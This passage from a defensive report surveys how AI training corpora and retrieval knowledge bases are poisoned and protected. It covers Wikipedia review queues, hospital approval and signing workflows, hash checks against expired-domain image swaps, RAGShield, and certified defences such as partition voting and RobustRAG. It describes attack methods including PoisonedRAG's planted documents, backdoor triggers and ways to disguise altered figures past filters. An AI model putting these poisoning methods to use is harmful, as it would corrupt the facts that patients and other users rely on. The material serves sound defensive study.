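3. An edit by an untrusted user goes into a queue, while readers continue to see the last approved version.
4. A volunteer with review rights approves the edit, reverses it, or corrects it and then publishes it.

The amount of protection depends on how editors earn trust. German Wikipedia automatically promotes an account after at least 300 edits, 30 of them with comments. This keeps out casual vandals, but a patient attacker could make 300 harmless edits and then change the dose without review.

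The wait also depends on how many reviewers there are. At the time of the study, German Wikipedia had 19,994 users with review rights, and half of the edits by people without accounts waited two hours or less. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 such users, and the median wait was more than 13 days. A wait that long keeps vandalism off the page, but it also leaves an error there for about two weeks after a newcomer has submitted a correction.

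A corpus builder can lose this protection by accident. The wiki stores unapproved edits as new page versions that readers don't see. If the builder copies the newest version of each page instead of the newest approved one, the corpus will contain edits nobody has reviewed.

### Using scores to order the queue

When reviewers can't keep up, a model can score each edit by how likely it is to be vandalism, so that they can review those with the highest scores first. In *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, Trokhymovych, Pintscher and colleagues present such a model for Wikidata, a large open database of facts whose entries mix structured data with text in many languages. They turn every kind of edit into text so that one multilingual language model can score them all.

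A model's errors do less harm when it ranks edits for human review than when it filters them out automatically. Suppose a wiki receives 1,000 edits a day, 10 of them malicious, and its reviewers have time for 200. If they pick edits at random, they will find about two of the malicious ones. If the model places eight of them in its top 200, the reviewers will find up to eight. The other 192 are false alarms, but each takes only a few minutes to read, and no legitimate text is lost.

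The two malicious edits that remain are probably the subtle ones, because the model gave them low scores. If edits go live automatically after a day, these two can be published without anyone reading them. If a person must approve every edit, they wait at the back of the queue and do no harm in the meantime.

Developers who reuse Wikipedia can get similar scores. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial data service, estimates how likely editors are to reverse each revision and flags articles about breaking news, according to *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*. A developer could keep the older version of an article until a risky revision has survived for a few days. The service stresses in *What are Credibility Signals* that its signals are not filters or verdicts on whether an edit is good, so the developer still has to decide how to use them.

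### What happened in 17 Wikipedia editions

Wikipedia's communities have long argued about whether review before publication drives people away. New editors like to see their work appear immediately, and reviewing takes experienced editors away from writing. Tran, Champion and colleagues tested whether these concerns were justified in 17 language editions that had adopted the FlaggedRevs review system, including German, Russian, Albanian and Esperanto.

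They compared the 12 months before each edition switched the system on with the 12 months after. To stop the largest editions from dominating the result, they measured each outcome in standard deviations within its own wiki. They then fitted a model of this form:

Y = β₀ + (each wiki's own trend) + β₁ · on + β₂ · on · time + ε

Y is the monthly outcome, such as the number of edits, and "on" is 0 before the change and 1 after it. β₁ measures any sudden jump when the system starts, β₂ measures any change in the trend afterwards, and ε is the variation the model doesn't explain.

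The clearest effect was on visible damage, measured as the number of edits that the public could see before somebody reversed them. For people without accounts, this number immediately fell by 1.78 standard deviations. That is a very large drop, given that a series that steps from one steady level to another halfway through changes by two standard deviations. The number fell by 1.76 for newly registered editors and by 1.27 for all editors together. It showed no statistically significant change for returning editors, most of whose edits needed no review.

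This is strong evidence that the queue works as intended, but part of the result follows from the design, because an edit held for approval can't cause visible damage if the reviewer rejects it. The measure also leaves out bad edits that reviewers approved and nobody reversed. These might include a false dose with a respectable reference, so the study can't show how well reviewers detect covert changes.

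The effects on contributors were small or uncertain:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did newcomers' edits improve? | No clear change in the share that editors reversed |
| Did people without accounts edit less? | Yes, by 0.63 standard deviations at the start |
| Did newly registered editors edit less? | No detectable change |
| Did newcomers return less often? | Slightly |

The drop among people without accounts is the most worrying of these. Tran, Champion and colleagues write that it is not significant after they correct for running many tests, but the p-value they report, 0.003, is below the corrected threshold of 0.00625, so it seems safer to treat the drop as real. Some of the missing edits would have been vandalism, but we can't tell from the study how many.

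The estimate of the return rate is based on records of nearly two million new editors. Before the change, the model predicted that 67% of registered newcomers whose first edits were not published would edit again within 60 days. After the change, the rate was about 2% lower.

The study found no detectable change, but it had an 80% chance of detecting a sudden change of 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. It also had no comparison group of editions without the system, and its main results cover only the first year. A collapse in participation would still have been visible, and the study found none.

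FlaggedRevs has spread less than these results might suggest. The foundation stopped new installations in April 2017 because of technical problems and the staff time needed to configure and maintain the software. Reviewers complained about the interface, and the software does not notify editors whether anyone has approved their work. An organisation that copies the idea should expect to pay for tools as well as reviewers.

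### Protecting an organisation's own knowledge base

Unlike Wikipedia, a company or hospital knows its staff by name, can require them to review changes, and can decide which version of a document its AI system uses. A sensible design has a working store, where staff write, and an approved store, which is the only one the AI system searches. A publishing program moves changes to the approved store after approval, and no other account can write there. Otherwise, an attacker could skip the review and write straight to the approved store.

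The organisation then has to choose its protected sources, the records whose changes a trusted reviewer must approve. Protecting everything is rarely practical. If hospital staff make 2,000 changes a week and each takes ten minutes to check, reviewing them all would take about 333 hours a week, or the full-time work of nine people. If only 30 of those changes affect doses, allergies or emergency procedures, one pharmacist could check them in five hours.

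Records need protection when a wrong answer could cause serious harm, especially if no other document would contradict it. A dose that appears in a single leaflet needs more care than a visiting hour that appears on every ward's page. When the hospital copies text from outside, such as an encyclopaedia article, it should also treat every new version as a proposed change and keep using the approved version until someone has compared the two. Deletions need review as well, since removing an allergy warning can be as dangerous as adding a false dose.

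The approver should know the subject and should not be the person who made the change. An IT administrator can confirm which account raised the dose from four tablets to six, but a pharmacist is more likely to know that six is wrong. The approver should see the old and new text side by side and check the figure against a source they find themselves, because an attacker will have carefully chosen any reference attached to the edit. It is also safer to appoint approvers by name, rather than promote people automatically after a certain number of edits, and to remove their approval rights when they change jobs.

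A second approval protects against a careless reviewer or a stolen account. If each reviewer misses one covert change in five, two who work independently will both miss only one in 25. In practice the second reviewer may trust the first and read less closely, so it helps to hide the first decision until both have finished. Two approvals double the work, which is a good reason to keep them for the most dangerous changes. A hospital's rules might look like this:

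| Change | Approval before use | Urgent route |
|---|---|---|
| A dose or an allergy warning | A pharmacist and a second clinician | On-call pharmacist alone, with a second review within a day |
| A treatment guideline | One specialist | On-call specialist |
| A telephone number or menu | None, but the system keeps the old version | Immediate |
| The list of approvers or protected records | Two managers from different departments | None |

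The last row matters because anyone who can appoint approvers, or take a record off the protected list, can get around all the other rules. Bulk changes should also need two approvals, since one bad import could replace hundreds of leaflets at once. (AI agents that write faster than people can read make all of this harder.)

Urgent corrections need a quick route, or the hold will cause harm. If a manufacturer announces that its published dose is too high, the hospital can't leave the old figure in use while two people find time to meet. The safest first step is to withdraw the record, which any clinician on duty could do. The system would then refer users to a pharmacist instead of showing a dose. The new figure can follow once the on-call pharmacist has confirmed it with the manufacturer.

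An attacker could misuse the quick route, for example by withdrawing a warning or sending a false "urgent" correction at night. Every withdrawal should therefore alert the record's usual approver, who can restore it. The on-call pharmacist should check urgent corrections by phoning the manufacturer on a number the hospital already has, not one given in the message. Staff should also need approval to restore an old version of a protected record, even one that passed review years ago, because it may contain a dose that doctors have since found unsafe.

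## The case for verifying provenance

Approval protects a document only if the AI system uses the text that the reviewer approved. Suppose a pharmacist approves a leaflet on Monday, and on Tuesday someone with access to the file server changes the dose from four tablets to six. The leaflet still counts as approved, but the pharmacist never saw the new dose. A program can catch this change without any medical knowledge if the leaflet has good provenance, meaning a verifiable record of where the data came from and who changed it.

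Checking whether a text has changed is much easier than checking whether it is harmful. A reviewer needs a pharmacist's knowledge or a trustworthy reference to judge whether six tablets is too many, but a program can confirm that a file is the approved one by comparing two short codes. This comparison is almost never wrong, and it detects plausible forgeries as reliably as clumsy ones. Xu and colleagues recommend provenance partly because fluent poisoned text gets past filters that look for odd text.

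### Web addresses that change hands

In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys an expired domain that a dataset's image links point to and replaces the images. Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten such datasets an attacker could take over. They counted a domain only if four lookups, from two data centres in May and August 2022, all found no record of it and a registrar offered it for sale. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images. In a private test, the team replaced only 1,000 images and left the captions unchanged, and the trained model then misclassified a chosen image as intended 60% of the time.

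Older lists are more exposed. Expired domains hosted 6.5% of the images in PubFig, a collection of celebrity photographs from 2010, compared with 0.7% for LAION-400M, which came out in 2021. New lists are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

This kind of attack harms only people who download the images after the domain changes owners. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset to see whether anyone was still downloading the images. They logged the requests and returned an error instead of an image. Over six months, they identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

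The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. In Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images, one domain had a new owner and different images, but the owner was a speculator who served advertisements. For LAION-400M, they could inspect only a sample of the domains with altered images, so they could have missed a small attack.

### Comparing hashes at download

To defend against this, the maintainer of the list computes a cryptographic hash, h = H(x), of each image x when first collecting it, and publishes the hash with the address and caption. A user who later downloads an image x′ from that address keeps it only if H(x′) = h. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash. The attacker can still buy the domain, but the user's software will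 discard any file that differs from the original.

Requiring images to match their original hash will also discard many harmless ones. Websites resize pictures, compress them again or replace them with sharper versions, and each of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had the original Conceptual Captions images from 2018 and downloaded them again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Requiring a match would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online. A filter with a false positive rate of 1% would have discarded about 29,000.

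Images can also change soon after a list is published. Within about five months of LAION-400M's release, roughly 175 million of its images no longer closely resembled the originals, according to a test that used an image model and was looser than comparing hashes. A changed image is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

Checking 1.8 million changed images by hand and approving the harmless ones would take the maintainer about 2,500 hours, at five seconds per image. The maintainer would also need the originals for comparison, and many maintainers never kept them.

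Perceptual hashes are useful for spotting accidental damage to images, but they don't stop an attacker who is trying to fool them. A perceptual hash is a short code that describes roughly what an image looks like, so a resized copy gets the same code or a very similar one. COYO-700M includes such hashes. Researchers have shown several ways to adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's. Even without this adjustment, a poisoned image that differs from the original only in a small patch may pass the check, because perceptual hashes tolerate small changes.

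Hashes also do nothing unless software checks them. Of the ten datasets, only PubFig and a similar collection, FaceScrub, came with cryptographic hashes of their images. Neither had an official download program, so people used scripts volunteers had written. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found that only one per dataset could verify the hashes. With the PubFig script that could, the user had to run the check separately.

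Larger datasets are easier to fix, because about three quarters of the requests the team logged came from one program, img2dataset. Carlini and colleagues added an option to it that verifies SHA-256 hashes, and the maintainers of six datasets now publish these hashes. Users still have to switch the option on and accept the loss of images. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

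The maintainer also has to hash the images themselves, and do so soon after collecting the captions. LAION-5B came with hashes of only the addresses and captions, which can't be used to detect a swapped picture. If the maintainer computes image hashes months after collecting the captions, a domain may have changed owners in between, and the hash would then certify the attacker's image.

### Following a leaflet from signature to index

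A hash is only as trustworthy as the place it comes from. Someone who can replace a leaflet on a hospital's server can probably replace a hash stored beside it. Digital signatures deal with this by tying the hash to a person. A careful hospital could handle its leaflet like this:

1. The pharmacist approves version 4 of the leaflet. The software computes the hash of the text and writes an attestation, a short record with this hash, the leaflet's name, the version number, the date and the hash of the attestation for version 3.
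2. The pharmacist signs the attestation with a private key, a secret number on a smart card. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce one.
3. The software sends the attestation to a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to alter or remove old ones unnoticed.
4. Before the leaflet enters the knowledge base, the publishing program recomputes its hash. It also checks the signature, the signer's right to approve doses, and the log entry.
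5. The program cuts the leaflet into passages, turns each into an embedding for search, and signs a list of the passages' hashes.
6. When somebody asks about the medicine, the system recomputes the hash of each passage it fetches and leaves out any that fail to match.

The link to version 3 in the first step creates a version history. If someone rewrites an old attestation, its hash changes and no longer matches the one recorded in the next version. The program should also reject any version older than the newest one in the log. Otherwise an attacker could bring back a leaflet with a withdrawn dose, because its signature would still be valid.

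Hospitals often forget the last two steps, or have no software that supports them. The hash of a whole leaflet can't be compared with the hash of one passage, so checking the leaflet only on entry leaves the indexed copy unprotected. A database administrator could later change "four" to "six" in the stored passage, and every document check would still pass.

The log guards against a dishonest publisher, or one whose systems an attacker has broken into. Such a publisher could show the auditor one version and the AI system another, each with a valid signature. A log makes this hard by combining all its entries into one hash. With four attestations, whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the operator computes

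root = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

and publishes the signed root. To prove that the third attestation is in the log, the operator supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The hospital's program already has h₃, so it can compute the root itself and compare. The proof needs one more hash each time the log doubles in size, which means about 20 hashes for a million entries. Nobody has to download the whole log, and since it contains only hashes and names, the leaflets themselves can stay private.

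The operator could still keep separate logs for different audiences. To catch this, independent monitors have to compare the roots they receive. Web browsers already rely on public logs for the certificates that identify websites, and Carlini and colleagues propose the same for datasets, so that everyone who downloads a list could confirm that they received the same addresses, captions and hashes as everyone else. They also suggest similar logs for the download programs, because a tampered program could skip the check.

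### What a valid signature leaves open

The main objection is that a valid signature shows whose key was used to sign a text, but not whether the text is true. Every check in the example will pass if a pharmacist signs the wrong dose, whether from misreading a table or out of malice, or if a thief has the smart card and its PIN.

Signing can make poisoned text look more trustworthy than it is. Suppose someone plants a false dose in an encyclopaedia article, and a member of hospital staff copies the article into a leaflet and signs it. The false dose now appears to come from the hospital. An attestation should therefore list a text's sources as well as the person who approved it.

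Signatures are still useful despite these serious failures. With signatures, an attacker who can write to the file server also needs an approver's key to change the dose, or two keys if the hospital requires two signatures. Signatures also make it easier to recover from a stolen key. The log shows when each attestation arrived, so the hospital can cancel the key and recheck everything signed since the theft. A thief can write a false date in an attestation but can't insert it among earlier log entries. The same records help staff trace a bad answer to its source.

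The objection has more force on the open web. Most pages carry no signature, and a wiki's history may show only that an unknown account made an edit. A developer could accept text only from publishers on an approved list, but Carlini and colleagues consider any choice of publishers ad hoc. A list of large, well-known publishers would also exclude the small clinic, along with much of what people write in less common languages. In Common Crawl's case, no trusted person looked at the pages when the crawler first copied them. A hash can show that the archive hasn't changed since then, but the pages may already have been poisoned.

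Verifying provenance is most useful where an organisation knows its writers and can require signatures, as in a hospital's own knowledge base. It is much less useful to a developer who trains on text from strangers.

### RAGShield

Few researchers have tested such measures on knowledge bases. Xu and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to April 2026, list 64 attack papers but only four that mainly protect or repair the store. Only two of the four concern provenance before an answer goes wrong. *D-RAG* spreads provenance records and access control across several parties, and *Proof-Carrying Answers* attaches cryptographic evidence to the path from a source to an answer. The other two trace bad answers back to the passages that caused them. The survey gives each paper one main category, so a paper that treats provenance as a secondary measure isn't counted among the four.

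*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) describes a defence for government services that answer questions about tax and benefits. The attacker is an insider with valid credentials who changes one number, for example by raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The defence checks signatures when documents arrive, but Xu and colleagues classify it among defences that act after retrieval because it mainly compares figures.

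Patil states as a formal result that, against an insider who holds a valid key, a system that checks only signatures does no better than one with no defence. The insider can sign the altered document, and the system will accept it.

Filters that compare embeddings miss the change too. When Patil changed a deduction from $15,000 to $65,000, the embeddings of the two passages had a similarity of 0.9998 out of 1. Across 174 altered passages, a filter that flagged any shift above 0.05 caught none. Patil also gives a proof that embeddings must miss such changes, but it assumes that a new number alters only its own part of the embedding. In modern language models, each word also affects the representation of the words around it, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof.

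RAGShield therefore adds two checks:

- It extracts each figure with its subject and unit, for example "standard deduction, single filer, 15,000, dollars", and compares it with the same figure in other sources. If three sources give $15,000 and none gives $15,500, it blocks the new passage.
- It keeps a calendar of when official figures normally change. The US tax agency, the IRS, announces new amounts in October or November, so a change in April looks suspicious.

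Patil tested RAGShield on 2,742 passages from five IRS publications, making five different changes to each of 86 figures. None of these 430 attacks succeeded against it, while 81.6% got past a filter that used embeddings alone.

The perfect score depends a lot on which figures Patil altered. He chose only those that appeared in at least two places, and built the reference list from the same publications before altering anything. RAGShield therefore always had a correct copy to compare with. The test left out 113 of the 199 distinct kinds of figure in the publications. When a figure has no second source, RAGShield marks it "unverified" and lets the passage through, unless the calendar check catches it. This would apply to a hospital that keeps only one leaflet on a rare medicine.

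The test of false alarms is also weak. RAGShield flagged none of 100 harmless passages, but these came from general encyclopaedia text and contained no official figures for it to check. Real tax documents are full of worked examples and last year's amounts, which could easily differ from the current ones. Patil gives no false positive rate for such documents.

Patil's paper includes attacks by someone who knows how RAGShield works, which Xu and colleagues say few defence papers do. Three of the seven ways of disguising a figure always succeeded: writing it in words, shortening it to "$15.5K", and giving it as a percentage of last year's amount. Patil argues that a language model is also less likely to repeat a disguised figure, but didn't measure this. The only test with a complete system used eight questions and a model with only 1.1 billion parameters. A larger model would probably have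 no trouble repeating "fifteen thousand five hundred dollars".

In a smaller test, comparing figures alone stopped all 100 attacks. So RAGShield's results provide little evidence for signatures. They suggest that an organisation worried about insiders should also compare important figures across sources, preferably ones that the same insider can't edit.

### Official guidance and legal duties

Security agencies nevertheless give provenance a central place. *AI Data Security*, joint guidance announced by the NSA in May 2025 and also published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), divides the work between those who make datasets and those who use them.

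Dataset makers should attach a hash to every item in a list of web addresses, download the items again from time to time, and remove or flag any that have changed. Users should check the hashes and discard any item that fails. Whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision with a method that future quantum computers can't break.

The guidance also says an organisation should sign a dataset on receipt and keep it in a database that only accepts additions. If someone crops an image permanently, the cropped version becomes a new entry with a note of the change. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate, and if the check fails, stop the run and audit the data. An exception allows old material to be deleted. This is practical, but an insider could use it as an excuse to remove records.

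The agencies recognise some of the limits. They warn that content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits, don't show whether the content is true. For web crawls, which have no trusted original to hash, they suggest trusting a captioned image only if it appears on many websites. If an organisation can't check crawled data properly, they advise against using it for now.

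The Australian Cyber Security Centre asks the makers of a dataset to certify, as far as they can, that it contains no malicious or inaccurate material. Nobody can know that about billions of web pages, and the Centre describes filtering at this scale as a best-effort task in the same text. A supplier can more honestly certify where the data came from, which checks it ran and what it found.

This guidance is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act creates legal duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Article 10 requires providers to manage their training, validation and test data properly, including by documenting how they collected it and where it came from. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including,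 where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists, they apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

Neither article prescribes hashes, signatures or logs, so a provider can choose other measures if they suit the risk. Neither mentions knowledge bases, and a document that a system only looks up is not obviously training data, although Article 15 also requires systems more generally to resist outsiders who exploit their weaknesses. A hospital that wants signed leaflets in its knowledge base may therefore have to require them in its contract with the supplier.

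## The case for limiting the influence of any one record

A filter may miss a record that gives a false dose, a tired reviewer may approve it, and a pharmacist with a valid key may sign it. Researchers who study certified robustness plan for such failures by limiting how much a few records can affect an outcome.

The main advantage of limiting any one record's influence is that nobody has to recognise the poison. If a system needs many records to agree before it gives an answer, one perfect forgery does no more harm than one crude one. Some of these systems also come with a certificate, a proof that a prediction can't change if at most a stated number of records are malicious. A filter's success against past attacks doesn't guarantee that it will stop new ones.

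The drawback is that a system built to ignore a lone malicious record will also tend to ignore a lone honest one.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, apply this idea to classifiers:

1. Run each training example through a hash function, which turns it into a whole number, and divide that number by k. The remainder assigns the example to one of k groups.
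2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Give each new input to all k models and count the votes for each label.
4. Return the label with the most votes.

Levine and Feizi hash an image by adding up its pixel values. An example's group must depend only on that example. If a developer instead assigned examples to groups in rotation, an attacker who inserted one near the front would shift all the later ones into different groups. With a hash, inserting or deleting an example changes only one group, and so at most one model's vote.

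The certificate follows from counting votes. Suppose the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. The most an attacker can do by inserting or deleting one example is to move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by two. After r changes, the margin is still at least n₁ − n₂ − 2r. Ignoring ties, the prediction stands as long as

r ≤ (n₁ − n₂)/2.

If 180 models vote for one label and 50 for the next, the prediction tolerates (180 − 50)/2 = 65 changes, which at worst leave the vote tied at 115 to 115. Editing an example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and inserts a new one that may land in another group. The guarantee therefore covers 65 insertions but only 32 edits.

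The developer can use this certificate without having a clean corpus. If attackers inserted at most 65 of the examples, removing them all would not change the prediction. The prediction could still be wrong, since models trained on clean data also make mistakes.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images were still classified correctly with a certificate.

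| Data | Models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

The certificate can never exceed half the number of models, so a strong guarantee requires many models. But each extra model leaves fewer examples for the others. With 3,000 models, each trained on about 20 images of digits, a single model was right only half the time, while the vote was right 93% of the time. Photographs are harder to learn from so few examples. The best guarantee for them covers nine changes, about 0.02% of the training set.

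The guarantee reduces accuracy much less if an attacker can change only the labels, as a dishonest crowdworker might. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and the developer divides only the labels among the groups. With 1,000 models, this version tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 and kept an accuracy of 89%.

Better voting may not improve the general guarantee much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that Deep Partition Aggregation is already close to the best possible defence, provided that it uses the learning method that needs the least data. According to the conjecture, if a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of N examples can tolerate only N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. A learner that needs 10,000 examples could then tolerate roughly 100 poisoned ones in a million. The paper proves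 the conjecture only for several particular cases.

Researchers have still found some improvements. *Improved Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* describes a method that splits the data into smaller groups and combines copies of them into larger, overlapping training sets. Other variants hold a run-off between the two leading labels, or train each model on data from a different period. Training by period protects against attacks that started too late, or were too short, to reach most of the periods.

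### Why language models are harder

Accuracy falls quickly on more difficult tasks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) used 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A single model chose the right category 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.9% for three models that voted and 18.3% for sixteen. Wang and Feizi used narrower networks for the smaller groups of photographs, so the sixteen models together took only 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for the single model. But they took nearly six times as long to classify the test images.

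Voting also helped against some attacks larger than the proof covers. Sixteen models can guarantee a result against at most eight changes. When Wang and Feizi planted 32 images with a visible backdoor trigger, the attack worked 70% of the time on the single model and 23% of the time on the sixteen. One or two poisoned images in a group are often too few to change the model trained on it. With 384 poisoned images, about 24 per group, the attack worked more than 97% of the time on both.

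The numbers are much worse for a large language model. To tolerate 250 malicious documents, the number that planted a backdoor in the experiments mentioned earlier, a developer would need at least 500 models, even if the models always agreed. Each model would get 22 billion tokens of an 11-trillion-token corpus. By the estimate that a model with 500 billion parameters needs all 11 trillion tokens, 22 billion would be enough for a model with about one billion parameters. Training 500 of these small models would take much less compute than training the large one, but a vote among them is unlikely to match its performance, and all 500 would have to run for every answer.

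Accuracy would fall most on rare facts. If only three documents in the corpus mention a certain medicine, at most three of the 500 models have learned anything about it from the corpus, and the other 497 could outvote them with guesses.

Language models also produce text instead of choosing from a short list of labels. Changing an early word affects everything after it, and two models that agree on a dose may phrase the sentence differently, which splits their votes. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token before moving to the next. Their method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, also calculates how many changes an attacker would need for a particular harmful answer to win.

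Suppose 500 models vote on a medicine's maximum dose, with 300 voting for four tablets, 150 for two and 50 for six. An attacker who wanted the answer to be two would have to move 75 votes from "four" to "two" to produce a tie at 225. An attacker who wanted six would have to move 125 votes from "four" to "six" to produce a tie at 175. The system is therefore better protected against the dangerous answer of six tablets than against changes in general.

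Ghitu and Wicker avoid training whole models from scratch by dividing only the fine-tuning data. They split 50,000 examples of an agent choosing among 150 software tools into 500 groups, and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. The models' joint choice was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the system choose a different tool. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model, though an operator with enough processors could run them all at once.

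Choosing a tool is close to classification, and the guarantee weakens quickly for longer text. In a test with 20 models trained on human preferences, ordinary majority voting could guarantee an average of only about the first six tokens of an answer against a single malicious change. The certificates also do not cover anything that happened before fine-tuning. All the copies start from the same pre-trained model, so they could all inherit a backdoor from it, and the backdoor could then decide every vote.

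### One model per source

A hash scatters each supplier's examples across all the groups. A few dozen poisoned examples do little harm, but a supplier who contributes 10,000 can influence every model. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, instead train one model per supplier, so a corrupt supplier controls only one model however much data it delivers. The method only works if the developer knows which supplier each example came from.

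It also avoids running many models for every user. The separate models, called teachers, jointly write new answers to the training questions, and the developer trains one final model on those answers. The simplest rule for combining the teachers' predictions gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

| Next word | Clean teacher | Poisoned teacher | Average | Lowest, rescaled |
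|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Six | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Two | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Averaging leaves "six" close behind at 0.4, while taking the lowest values makes "four" twice as likely as "six".

A stricter rule accepts a change from the original model only if every teacher made it. Narang and colleagues tested this with four teachers, all trained to classify users' requests and three also trained on bad medical advice. Across this test and two with fewer bad teachers, the final models gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5% of medical answers. They classified at least 86% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the original model.

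When all four teachers had to agree, one clean teacher was enough to block the bad advice, but this rule also blocks any useful skill missing from one supplier's data. When Narang and colleagues required only three of the four to agree, 36 of 80 medical answers were bad. The method has no certified guarantee, and it works only if more suppliers teach the useful skill than share any one harmful behaviour. Narang and colleagues warn that one actor could pose as several suppliers.

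### How PoisonedRAG gets around a large knowledge base

Limiting the influence of any one record takes less computation in a knowledge base than in a training corpus, because the model doesn't have to be retrained. But the system answers each question from a few passages, so an attacker only has to affect those.

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) describes PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues in which the attacker can add documents but can't change the model or the user's question. Each planted document has one part that gets the search system to fetch it and another that states the false answer. Five documents per question were enough for a success rate above 90%, even in collections the size of Wikipedia.

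Five documents make up about 0.0002% of the 2.68 million in the Natural Questions dataset. That share hardly matters, because the search system retrieves the planted documents and leaves out nearly all the others.

Bin Munir and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 questions from each of three datasets. The system fetched 50 passages per question, so the five planted ones made up at most a tenth of the passages given to the model. The attack still succeeded on 67% of the questions from Natural Questions, 87% of those from HotpotQA and 64% of those from MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. Many of the genuine passages probably had no information about the answer, so they did not contradict the planted ones.

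### RobustRAG

When a model reads all its passages together, one persuasive passage can override the rest. RobustRAG, a 2024 defence by Xiang and colleagues, prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately. Ghitu and Wicker describe two versions. One collects the keywords that appear in many of the answers and has the model write a final answer from them. The other combines the next-token probabilities from each passage and accepts a token only if it leads by a wide margin.

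Suppose the system fetches ten passages about a medicine. Seven lead to the answer "four tablets", two lead to "six", and one gives no dose. If a keyword must appear in at least three answers, the system keeps "four" and discards "six".

The certificate works much like the one for training. A planted passage adds a false vote and may also push a genuine passage out of the ten retrieved. If all ten originally gave the right dose, a simple majority vote would still return it with four planted passages, but five, the number PoisonedRAG plants, would produce a tie.

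Answering from each document separately works poorly when a question needs facts from several. One document may say which tablet a ward uses and another may give that tablet's maximum dose, so neither alone can answer a question about the ward's maximum dose. In a test by Bin Munir and colleagues on HotpotQA, which contains many such questions, RobustRAG cut the attack's success rate to 1% but answered only 5% of the questions correctly. The researchers used a simplified version at an aggressive setting and draw no conclusion about the method from that result. The model also has to run once per passage, so each answer takes more computation.

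### Two systems called RAGuard

Two unrelated defences share the name RAGuard. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, which retrieves more passages than usual so that genuine ones dilute the planted ones. It then removes passages that are suspiciously similar to the question. It also splits each passage in two and compares how well a language model predicts each half, because a planted document often joins two ill-matched parts.

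Cheng and colleagues also offer a theorem. It assumes that the model answers correctly whenever more than half of its passages are honest. If p is the poisoned share that survives the filters and k is the number of passages, then

accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−ck), where c = ⅓(½ − p)²p.

The theorem guarantees very little. With five passages, its right-hand side never rises above about 3%, whatever p is. It also calculates p from the poisoned share of the whole knowledge base, as if the search picked passages at random, but PoisonedRAG succeeds because the search does not. Any case for this system therefore has to rest on experiments.

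The July 2026 system, by Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, tests how much each passage affects the answer. It combines a search model trained to rank poisoned passages lower with a filter that works as follows:

1. Generate an answer from all the fetched passages.
2. Remove one passage, generate the answer again, and repeat for each of the others.
3. Measure the similarity s between each new answer and the original, and how far the model's uncertainty falls, ΔH.
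4. Give the removed passage the score (1 − s) + 0.5 × ΔH, counting ΔH as zero if the uncertainty rose.
5. Discard the passage with the highest score and generate the final answer.

If removing a planted passage changes the dose from six to four, s might be 0.4 and ΔH 0.2, for a score of 0.7. Removing one of several genuine passages that give the same dose might leave s at 0.98 and the uncertainty unchanged, for a score of 0.02.

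With this filter, the measured attack success rate fell to zero in every completed test on Natural Questions, with 5% to 30% of the data poisoned. However, the poison in these tests was fairly weak, as at most 1.1% of attacks succeeded against an ordinary keyword search with no defence. Using the filter with five passages requires the model to generate six answers before the final one.

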